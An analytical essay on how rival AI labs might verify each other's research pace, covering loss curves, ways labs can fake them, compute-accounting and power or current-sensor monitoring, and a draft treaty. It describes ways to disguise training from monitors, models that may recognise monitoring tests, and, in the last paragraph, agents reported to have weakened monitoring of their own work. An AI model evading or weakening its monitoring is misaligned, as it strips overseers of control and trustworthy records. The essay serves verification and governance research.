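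OpenAI had already asked for something like this. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for common ways to measure progress and shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put Pachocki's idea into a broader plan, described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Under the plan, limits on how far AI may exceed people could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where that threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen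 to a lab that crossed it.

### Seven times faster, or two years late?

According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with almost three years at the older rate.

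This does not establish an acceleration factor of 7 for OpenAI's research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Mowshowitz notes that loss had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which is consistent with that explanation. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small.

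Capability scores don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. In 2024 the mismatch was reversed. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun that year, points out that OpenAI's capability scores began rising roughly twice as fast when reasoning models arrived, but that the loss curve shows no such change. A rival that watched only OpenAI's loss would have missed the speedup in 2024 and probably overestimated the one in 2026.

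### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

The two curves cannot show which lab is ahead. Each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Even the slopes must be compared carefully, because a year's progress may lower the loss more on one kind of text than on another. Readers can still conclude that both labs' losses have fallen over time and that both labs had an unreleased model in November.

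Kaplan grants that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It also has an advantage over a limit on compute, because it falls when a lab learns to train more efficiently. That advantage matters more than outsiders may have assumed, because most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, who disclosed this at almost the same time.

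Kaplan objects that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, that labs can shift the figure through their training and evaluation choices, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models illustrate the problem. The losses and capability scores below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and the scores use Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

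| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |

If the labs had agreed in 2024 not to go below 0.90 on OpenAI's scale, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Pretraining still matters, since GPT-4.5 scored ten points above GPT-4o, but reinforcement learning accounted for much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

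Pushing labs towards reinforcement learning could also make their models less safe, because a model rewarded for results may learn to get the reward in ways nobody intended. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, then apply them all once the limit moved. If gw is right about OpenAI, this has already happened by accident, when two years of stalled pretraining ended in a fall seven times as steep as before.

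Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than the headlines suggested. Pachocki had acknowledged that loss does not capture the gains from reasoning, and proposed limits that also used other measurements. Kaplan wrote that a complete regime would have to mitigate the drawbacks of using loss, but he did not reject it. He would measure overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring and the degree to which AI speeds up AI research, and he offered to share data with OpenAI and others. These quantities are closer to what a rival fears but harder to measure. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method, and a model that recognises a monitoring test may not show what it can evade.

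### How the number can mislead

Benchmark designers usually worry about inflated scores, but under a limit on loss, a lab that wanted to cheat would need a bad score, which is much easier to produce than a good one. The lab could run its evaluation so that the model's probability for every correct token came out 10% lower. This would raise the loss by −ln 0.9, or 0.105, without changing the model's abilities, so a lab whose model had a loss of 0.76 would report about 0.87. An outsider who received only the final figure could not detect the change.

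A lab could also do this more discreetly through its choice of training data. If the test consists of code, the lab can leave some code out of pretraining and train the model on it after taking the measurement. An honest lab might also change its loss unintentionally by adjusting its mix of code and prose for good commercial reasons. According to KIberblick, Google DeepMind researchers showed in January that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

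Leaked test data pushes the figure the other way. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.80, but 5% of the test text slips into its training data and it memorises those passages, so its loss on them falls to 0.05. The average becomes 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.76. On OpenAI's scale, the drop from this small leak would look like the step that brought solutions to open mathematical problems. A lab's own code is especially prone to such leaks because programmers copy it between projects.

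Loss is averaged per token, so it also depends on how a lab splits text into tokens. If the negative logarithms for a 1,000-character passage add up to 200 for two labs' models, the loss is 0.80 for a lab that splits the passage into 250 tokens and 1.00 for a lab that splits it into 200, although both models predicted the passage equally well. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the new way of splitting text that the company adopted with GPT-4o.

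Even with perfect measurements, rivals could not tell how large each step was, because no model can get its loss below some unknown minimum. If that minimum were 0.60 on OpenAI's test, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove only about a sixth. Pachocki warns that small improvements near the minimum could correspond to large jumps in ability.

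### What a common test would need

Labs could solve the problem of units by dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens. They would also have to agree on exactly when in training to measure and on how much preceding text the model sees, since more context makes prediction easier.

Choosing the test text is harder. The text should cover several kinds of writing, so that no lab can shift the result by neglecting one, and it should be newer than the models' training data. It also has to stay secret from the labs until the test. A neutral assessor could write or collect fresh text for each round, run each lab's model on it, and reuse a few old passages so that rounds can be compared. The assessor would need access to the labs' unreleased models, and a lab could still cheat by supplying a weaker one.

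A common test of loss would still not measure gains from reinforcement learning. The labs would have to pair it with capability tests on the finished model and agree to stop at either limit. They would also need to define adequate monitoring as exactly as they define loss. So far they have proposed milestones without saying how a lab would prove it had reached one. A lab that could certify its own monitoring could exceed any limit whenever it chose.

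### What the two labs gave away

Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, so the disclosure put the company at some disadvantage. The figures also showed a long stall in pretraining and then a sharp acceleration, which a lab trying to look slow would have hidden. That makes them somewhat more believable, although a lab that wanted to impress investors would have been glad to publish the acceleration.

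Anthropic's reply suggests that a company can become less secretive when a rival discloses first. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected without inside knowledge that METR's unredacted assessment of Anthropic already contained the company's loss figures. If so, Anthropic withheld the figures in November, saying they could help competitors, then published them in December, and the main change in between was that OpenAI had gone first.

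Neither curve shows research that is still under way. As with a capability score, a lab can add a point to the curve only after it has trained a model, and it can leave the point out. A lab could hand over all its research decisions to AI in January and publish an unremarkable curve until its next large model was ready.

Mowshowitz called on Google and every other frontier lab to publish too. Lorica's summary of the exchange on 6 December mentions figures only from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two labs can compare curves without the others, but they can hardly keep to a limit by themselves, even if competition law let them agree on one. Suppose OpenAI would respect a limit only if it were two-thirds sure that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the leading Chinese lab all would too. If it were 90% sure of each, and their decisions were independent, it would be only 59% sure of all five.

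## What could be checked without opening up the lab?

Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves. A rival would have more confidence in a declaration it could test, but a lab will refuse any test that exposes its methods. Most proposals therefore rely on counting compute, because AI chips are expensive, specialised and bulky, whereas an algorithm can be stored on a memory stick.

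In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks, confirming that the declared uses of compute are true and confirming that there are no undeclared ones. A lab that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever check was weaker. For example, if the checks would expose 95% of false records of computing jobs but only 20% of hidden data centres, the lab would build a hidden data centre.

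| Method | What it could show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, permits and sales records | Where large data centres are, and who owns most chips | In use |
| Register of all AI chips | Whether any chips are missing | Proposal |
| Power meter on a data centre | Whether one large training run dominates it | Simulation |
| Current sensor on a chip | Whether the chip is training a model or running one | Prototype on single chips |
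| Taps on network cables | Whether traffic matches the declared jobs | Design |
| Rerunning sampled jobs in a trusted facility | Whether a declared job really ran | Proposal |
| Confidential computing | The result of an agreed test on secret data | On sale, with doubtful security |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether a secret calculation was correct | Research |

### From outside the fence

An AI data centre stands out from other large buildings mainly because of its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI has used satellite images, permits and company documents to locate facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

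Sales records cover more chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. New chips would be easier to follow, and a register could start at the factory, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three firms make the memory that AI chips need.

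These methods reveal roughly how much computing a lab could do, but not what the computing is for. A data centre would look the same from above if a lab moved half its chips from serving customers to running research agents. Counting the chips a lab owns can also mislead, because labs rent many of the chips they use. A cloud company's billing records could show how much a lab rented, but not what it used the chips for.

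Electricity consumption is a better clue to how chips are being used. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed software that follows this rhythm as it drifts. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the software still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same loss by 93% to 267%.

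The researchers have not yet tested the software on measurements from a real data centre. In their simulation, they gave one main run 90% of the AI power and treated eight smaller runs as background. In a research lab, the smaller runs may be the experiments that a rival wants to know about.

### Compute accounting, step by step

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed verifying limits on large training runs by having chips log their activity and inspectors rerun parts of the training. To adapt this to research, a lab would first log every job's code, data, chips, running time and declared purpose. Much of this log already exists. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* points out that AI companies constantly save records of experiments and jobs, though it argues for sending human auditors into labs instead.

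Each day the lab would put its log through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and send the fingerprint to the checker. The checker couldn't reconstruct the log from the fingerprint, but changing even one character of the log would produce a different one, so the lab couldn't rewrite its records later without being detected. After receiving the fingerprint, the checker would pick jobs at random, and the lab would supply the code and data for those jobs to a facility that both sides trust. The facility would rerun part of each job and compare the results.

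Baker and colleagues describe how such a facility might work. The checker would supply and guard the chips so the lab could not tamper with them. The lab would control the doors and cables so nothing could leave except a small, agreed amount of information, such as "pass" or "fail". The room might need shielding against radio emissions, and the lab's guards would make sure nobody carried out a storage device. The RAND paper still listed building such facilities among its open problems.

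A rerun may not match the original exactly because chips can round numbers differently, so the checker has to allow some tolerance. A lab might also fabricate a record that passes a partial rerun, and catching that takes further tests. Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include rerunning jobs. The proposal by Harack and colleagues at Oxford, for example, includes cryptographic proofs of training but not reruns.

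A checker can catch false declarations by sampling relatively few jobs. Suppose a lab misdeclares 1% of its jobs. The chance that 300 randomly chosen jobs were all declared correctly is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false entry, whether the lab ran 30,000 jobs or 30 million. If a rerun exposes a false entry only half the time, the chance of catching the lab falls to 78%. If the lab misdeclares only 0.1% of its jobs, a sample of 300 would catch it just 26% of the time even with perfect reruns, and the checker would need to sample about 3,000 jobs to get back to 95%.

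Jobs also differ in size. A lab could put all its secret research into one enormous job among 100,000, and a sample of 300 would include that job only 0.3% of the time. The checker should weight the sample by compute, so that a job that used 1% of the chip-hours has a 1% chance of being picked on each draw.

No sample, however large, will include a job run on undeclared chips. The checker also has to confirm that the declared jobs account for all the declared chips' time, and use sales records and satellites to look for undeclared chips. In 30 days, 100,000 chips supply 72 million chip-hours. If the lab's declared jobs add up to 65 million, the missing 7 million equal about 9,700 chips running all month. Idle or broken chips may explain some of that gap.

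Power readings seem a natural way to test that explanation, since a busy chip draws more than an idle one. But the energy per operation varies with the numbers the chip is multiplying, their precision and the chip's voltage, all of which the lab controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power meter could miss. Leaving out overheads such as cooling, the energy limit on hidden work, as a share of the machine's capacity, is

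*h* × (*b* − *a*) / *c*,

where *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest plausible energy per declared operation, and *c* is the lowest energy per hidden operation. Suppose declared work uses half the capacity and costs between 1 and 1.5 units of energy per operation, while hidden operations cost 0.5. The lab can run its declared work at the low cost, and spend the energy it saves on hidden work equal to 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 50% of capacity.

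Based on measurements from Nvidia's A100 chips, hidden work could equal 116% of capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. When the checker could also rerun the declared work under matching conditions and impose the tightest restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9%. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that would still allow undeclared research equivalent to the work of about 5,900 chips.

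### Telling one use of a chip from another

A sensor close to the chip can pick up much more than a meter that records total energy. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other workloads. On models it had not seen before, their software distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was the brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's weights.

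In a further test, four ways of disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%. The most effective disguise mixed small updates to part of the model into its ordinary use. The software detected this only 48% to 88% of the time, but adding a rule to check for the dip raised detection to at least 98%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained software only on the electrical pattern of declared work, so that it would flag anything else. It caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But someone first has to record the declared work on the lab's own chips, and the lab could interfere with the recording. When Kimpson hid 18 samples of training among 340 calibration samples, the software stopped detecting one form of hidden training entirely. No alarms revealed the fault,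 and the software still passed a test with ordinary training.

The harder task in checking research pace is telling a research agent from a customer's coding assistant. None of these studies attempted it, and electricity use alone may never be enough, since the same model may be generating text in both cases. Similarly, a small experiment and a routine adjustment to a customer's model would both look like training.

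Network traffic might help show how much compute a lab uses internally. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would log traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later verification. Customers' requests have to cross that link, so a checker could compare them with the compute the lab says it used for customers. The rest of the compute would be internal use, including research agents. A lab could still disguise its researchers' requests as a customer's, so the checker would need billing records too. The gateway is only a schematic design so far.

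### Proving a total without showing its parts

A lab might agree to reveal its total research compute but not the size of each project, which could show rivals where it expects a breakthrough. Cryptographers have a standard way to do this. For each project the lab publishes a sealed value,

*C* = *u*^*x* × *v*^*r*,

where *x* is the project's compute, *r* is a random number that conceals it, and *u* and *v* are public values in a suitable number system. Multiplying the sealed values adds up the exponents. The lab can therefore reveal only the sum of the *x*s and the sum of the *r*s, and anyone can check these against the product. If three projects used 20, 30 and 50 units, a rival would learn that the total was 100 but nothing about the split. The lab would also have to prove that no *x* is negative, or it could invent a project of −40 to lower the total.

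This would prove that the sealed numbers add up, but not that they are true. A lab that sealed 20 for a project that used 60 would pass, so the checker would still have to compare the entries with sampled jobs. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the underlying data, can in principle show that a particular model produced a particular output. But Kimpson and colleagues note that a "hollow" model can pass such proofs with little computation, and that proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation.

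Confidential computing is closer to practical use. It is a chip feature that lets only an agreed program read encrypted data and signs the result to confirm which program ran. A lab and its checker could agree on a program that reads the job log and outputs one figure, such as the share of compute that research agents used. Nvidia sells chips with this feature, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted some versions of it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology.

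Baker and colleagues doubt that the current versions are secure enough for rival states. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions and related security features, and manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws in chips they have already made. Replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the feature also does not yet support jobs that run across several AI chips, which rules out checking a large training run from inside. This limitation matters less for a pace declaration, because adding up a log is a much smaller job.

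### Does research use enough compute to notice?

Most of these methods work better for one large training run than for thousands of small experiments. A former US executive order, for example, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, far more than a small experiment uses.

There is good evidence that important research can be done with little computing capacity. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took less computing capacity than eight H100s. Eight chips are 0.008% of a 100,000-chip data centre, far below the 5.9% that even the most restrictive power audit could miss. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

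A lab can invent methods on a few chips, but it may need thousands to learn which ones to keep. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and the value of some of the most important innovations depends on scale. Large-scale tests would be much easier to detect than the small experiments.

AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought the time experiments take would limit progress even if AI labour were abundant. But they expected that labour to get more out of the same compute by removing subtle bugs, choosing better experiments and stopping failed ones early. Their guesses for the overall pace ranged from 2 to 20 times today's, and they stressed how uncertain they were.

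In the formula that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, software progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labour and *C* is research compute. If a lab cut its research compute to a fifth and kept the same labour, progress would slow by a factor of 5^0.45, or about 2. But AI agents also run on chips, so if they did all the labour and their number also fell to a fifth, progress would slow fivefold. Compute should therefore become a better guide to pace as AI takes over more of the research, unless the agents become more efficient.

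Scher concludes that the severity of the compute bottleneck is "not publicly established". Until it is, a rival can treat a large rise in research compute as a warning, but should not treat flat compute as evidence that the pace of research is steady.

### Watching researchers as well as chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), aims to halt progress towards superintelligence by restricting both chips and research. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Countries would have 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a monitored facility. Inspectors could measure power, rerun declared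 jobs or require cables between chips that are fast enough to run a model but too slow to train one. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

The draft restricts research because better algorithms would gradually make the limits on chips ineffective. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, work that once took 10,000 chips would take about 370, too few for satellites to find reliably. The 16-chip limit would also still allow some algorithmic research. A cluster that size would need two years to reach the banned level of training, but it has twice the capacity used for about half of the innovations in Barnett's study.

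Under the draft, the United States and China would cover the gap by monitoring people. They would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track where those researchers were employed, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum. The draft describes this as feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

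That plan quickly became outdated. According to the paper that proposed it, models as of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence just by running. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research. Inspectors can't interview an AI agent's former colleagues or offer the agent asylum, but Scher points out that intensively monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people.

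The draft's inspections of suspected secret sites also have a political weakness. A country would have to open a site within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's executive council approved the inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to monitor research, and one of them could be adapted to measure pace. In that method, an AI model would read a lab's code, experiment logs and research documents, and release only its findings on whether the lab had broken the rules. A similar model in a trusted facility could read a random sample of research records and report the share of experiments that AI agents had chosen themselves. A rival would learn how far the lab had automated its decisions without seeing any of the experiments.

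This is still only a proposal, and Scher identifies several ways it could fail. Inspectors would need to know that the review happened every time it should, and that the reviewing model was competent, was not sabotaging the process and could not be tricked by text planted in the records. Two rival labs would also have to agree on which model to use, and neither would want to rely on one the other had built.

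## Which signals would be cheap to fake?

A dishonest lab would need only an afternoon to fake some of the evidence described so far, but it would need help from suppliers, payroll staff and outside auditors to fake other parts. A rival should give more weight to evidence that many people would have to help fake, though some of that evidence reveals almost nothing about the pace of research.

### Looking slow and looking fast

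Labs have reasons to lie about the pace of their research in both directions. They want to look slow to regulators, who might restrict them, and to rivals, who might speed up in response, but fast to investors and to recruits hoping to work on the most advanced models. Chan and colleagues point out that a trial comparing AI working alone with mixed teams of people and AI could embarrass a lab whatever the result. If the mixed teams did much better, the lab would find it harder to market its agents. If AI did better alone, the public might worry about unemployment or a runaway acceleration.

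A rival should ask who a statement was meant for. A lab risks a lower share price if it tells investors that its research has slowed, so that claim is more believable than the same claim made to a regulator.

Public statements discourage lying a little because investors and regulators hear the same claim. If exaggerating its pace would help a lab with investors as much as it would hurt it with regulators, the lab has no reason to exaggerate publicly. If it can talk to each audience privately, it can exaggerate to investors and tell regulators something else.

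### What Anthropic told each audience

In 2026 Anthropic described its pace to several audiences, and anyone can compare most of the results.

| When | Main audience | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|---|
| April | Readers of the technical report on Mythos Preview | "Well short of" a lasting doubling due to AI |
| August | The public, in the risk report | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
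| August | METR, in the private version | Plausibly more than 2 overall |
| September | Readers of the technical report on Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| October and November | Investors, in the share sale filing | Claude writes over 90% of the code, engineers contribute over 45 times as much of it, and the company "may imminently meet" its threshold of 2 |

The investor figures come from two Anthropic filings, one made public in October and the other, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported the share of code written by Claude from the October filing. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), Anthropic gave the share for September in the amended filing and compared daily code per engineer in the third quarter with the 2024 average.

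These statements don't plainly contradict each other, because they cover different dates and quantities. But the public risk report gave only an upper limit, while investors got the largest multiple.

A rival can test whether a claim about code output fits a claim about overall progress. In a July note that some METR colleagues dispute, Kwa (2026) estimated how much more research people do when they produce *M* times as much code. If they spent a share *β* of their time coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, their research output rises by a factor of *M*^*β*. With eight times the code and half the time spent coding, that is 8^0.5, or 2.83. Overall progress also depends on compute, so Kwa raised this to the power 0.55 and got 1.77, which is compatible with a claim that progress has sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

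The same calculation for 45 times the code gives 6.7 for researchers' output and 2.85 for overall progress, which would put Anthropic well past its threshold. However, Kwa's method is much less reliable at 45 times the code than at 8, because the answer depends heavily on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If it mostly can't (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), overall progress only about doubles. AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code on tasks that allowed AI. Also adjusting for the middle of that range brings the result just below 2.

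The investor figure raises a question about definitions, though it doesn't prove that the risk report was misleading. By Kwa's account, code per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. A rise to 45 times in the third quarter would be more than a fivefold increase in three months. Claude may have improved that much, or it may have begun writing longer code. Anthropic may also have counted differently. The figure of 8 was an average over everyone who had contributed code in the past year, so leaving out occasional contributors would raise it even if nobody's work changed.

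Revenue would have been a poor guide to the same quarter. It rose 45% in three months to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing for this company in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

Under American law, investors who lose money can sue a company over false statements in such a filing. The threat of a lawsuit makes the filing riskier to falsify than a blog post, but it deters exaggeration more than understatement. It also gives companies a reason to list every conceivable danger. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that the company said little about risks to everyone else. Since a warning protects the company from lawsuits, it is weak evidence of what its executives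 believe, and "may imminently meet" could partly be legal caution.

The business plan is more informative. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If Anthropic later declared that it was slowing down, a rival could ask what had replaced that plan.

### Four ways to mislead without a false number

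A lab can relabel work, for instance by describing capability research as safety testing or counting its own researchers as customers. It can also report selectively. Chan and colleagues expect labs to publish strong benchmark results voluntarily and perhaps omit weak ones, but a lab trying to look slow would do the reverse. It can move work to a partner, subsidiary or rented data centre that the declaration does not cover, or leave its best model out of the measurement.

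In each case, every published figure may be correct, so rechecking them would not expose the problem. A rival has to find out what is missing, as nuclear inspectors learned in North Korea. Reporting total compute before dividing it into categories makes relabelling less useful. Agreeing on the list of tests in advance limits selective reporting. Suppliers' records can reveal work done elsewhere, and a lab could also be required to list every model its staff use and the date they first got access.

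### The signals compared

The table below lists signals from easiest to hardest to fake for a lab that is speeding up but wants to look slow. The ratings are judgements.

| Signal | What a lie would cost | Chance of being caught | Who or what must agree | What a rival learns if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Almost nothing | Low | A few executives | Little |
| Release dates | Sales lost by waiting | Low, since the dates are real | Nobody outside the lab | Little |
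| Selected benchmark scores | Almost nothing | Low | One testing team | What some models can do |
| Staff surveys | Little | Low | Whoever writes and reports the survey | What staff believe |
| Share of AI-written code | Little, but more in a securities filing | Low to moderate | Code records and a definition | How far AI has taken over coding |
| Pretraining loss | Little | Low without a common test | One team and its test data | Past progress in one stage of training |
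| Declared compute allocation | Moderate | Moderate | Job records, cloud bills and accounts | How much research AI may be doing |
| Headcount | Moderate | High | Payroll, tax records and staff | Little |
| Total power and chip stocks | High | High for large sites, low for small ones | Utilities, chip suppliers and satellite images | The most computing the lab could do |
| Protected whistleblowers | High, since many people must stay silent | Depends on how many know | Every employee who knows | Much from a report, little from silence |
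| Embedded assessors | High | Moderate to high | Records, staff and the assessor's own tests | More than from any other signal, if the lab allows publication |
| Sampled compute logs | High | High on declared chips, low elsewhere | Logs, reruns and chip counts | What the declared chips were doing |
| Giving up research compute | Very high | High if an outsider controls the chips | The new user, cloud bills and power readings | That the lab will accept slower research |

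Headcount and power use are hard to fake, but they are poor guides to the pace of research. Compute allocation is more useful. It is also easier to fake, though less so once someone compares the declared allocation with total power use and the total number of chips.

### Rankings open to dispute

Staff surveys may be easier to fake than they look. Many people have to answer them, but a lab that chooses the question, the sample and the summary can mislead without a single false answer. Redwood Research asked Anthropic for the exact survey question it had used and how long people had spent answering. Anthropic could also say if it did not consider the survey very meaningful. METR ran a larger and more detailed survey, described in a May note (METR, 2026). It asked respondents about the value of AI tools in three ways, and for one of them also asked for estimates for March 2025 and March 2027.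 The extra questions make careless answers easier to spot, though the answers are still opinions.

The share of code written by AI is slightly harder to fake because a lab stores every change to its code. According to Chan and colleagues, Google reported that AI generated 50% of its new code. Anthropic reports over 90%, but some of that gap may come from what each company counts as written by AI.

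Pretraining loss ranks below a rough percentage of compute because it is easier to fake, even though a loss of 0.76 looks more scientific than "about 30% of our compute". One small team can produce the loss figure using text that nobody else may see, whereas the percentage has to be consistent with the lab's chips, its cloud bills and what it tells investors. If the lab told investors that serving customers took 60% of its compute and told a rival that research took 20%, the rival could ask about the remaining 20%.

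The value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know the truth. If 200 employees know a declaration is false, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the total falls to 18%. If only ten people know, the chance is 10% even with good protection against dismissal. Chan and colleagues warn that automation could leave a handful of people in charge of AI development, and those people would also be the only possible witnesses. Whistleblowing would therefore be weakest at the most automated lab, where a rival would most want it.

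Sampled logs rank above assessors because rerunning a random sample of jobs leaves less to the judgement of people a lab could win over. An assessor depends on records that the lab supplies and on staff who may be afraid to talk. But a rival choosing today should prefer assessors, because they already work inside labs and can ask why a model was missing from a list, while a trusted facility for rerunning jobs is still a proposal.

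Giving up compute is at the bottom of the table because it would slow an automated lab posing as an ordinary one more than it would slow a lab that really was ordinary. Ryan Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa used for Anthropic, implies that giving up half of its research compute would slow a lab by a factor of 1.37 if people did all the labour, and by a factor of 2 if AI agents did, since the agents need chips too.

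However, giving away half its compute may not set a lab back for long. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, and a lab growing at that rate would replace the missing half in less than eight months. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, so even a large gift of chips today might be small compared with what it has on order. A continuing cap on research compute would be a better signal than a one-time gift, but an outsider would have to control the surplus chips, or the lab could quietly rent them back. An offer to slow down if others do requires no sacrifice until they accept, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that Anthropic still does not intend to slow down alone.

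### When AI writes the records

In arms control, the usual assumption is that people write the declarations and know whether they are true. In an automated lab, one family of models might run an experiment, write it up, decide who led it and watch for misconduct. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research came from ratings by the company's own models, and any bias in those ratings would carry over into the forecasts outsiders have already based on the estimate. Mowshowitz quotes one by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

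AI can also improve records. Chan and colleagues note that agents leave logs, chains of thought and other traces that make their work easier to audit than a person's. A lab can also monitor agents continuously, which human researchers would not accept. But these advantages depend on the agents not tampering with the records or the monitoring. In October OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work.

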